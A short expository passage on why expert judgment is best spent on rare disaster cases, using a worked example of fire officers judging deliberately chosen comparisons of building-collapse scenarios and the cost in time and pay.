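Judging rare disasters is often the best use of expert time, because the cheap substitutes are least reliable for them. Suppose one practice scenario in 1,000 involves a partial collapse with people still inside. A random set of 1,000 comparisons, each from a different scenario, has a 37% chance of containing none of these. The developer would need about 50,000 random comparisons to get 50 of them. Asking three fire officers about each of 50 deliberately chosen comparisons takes two and a half hours of expert time and costs $112 in pay.
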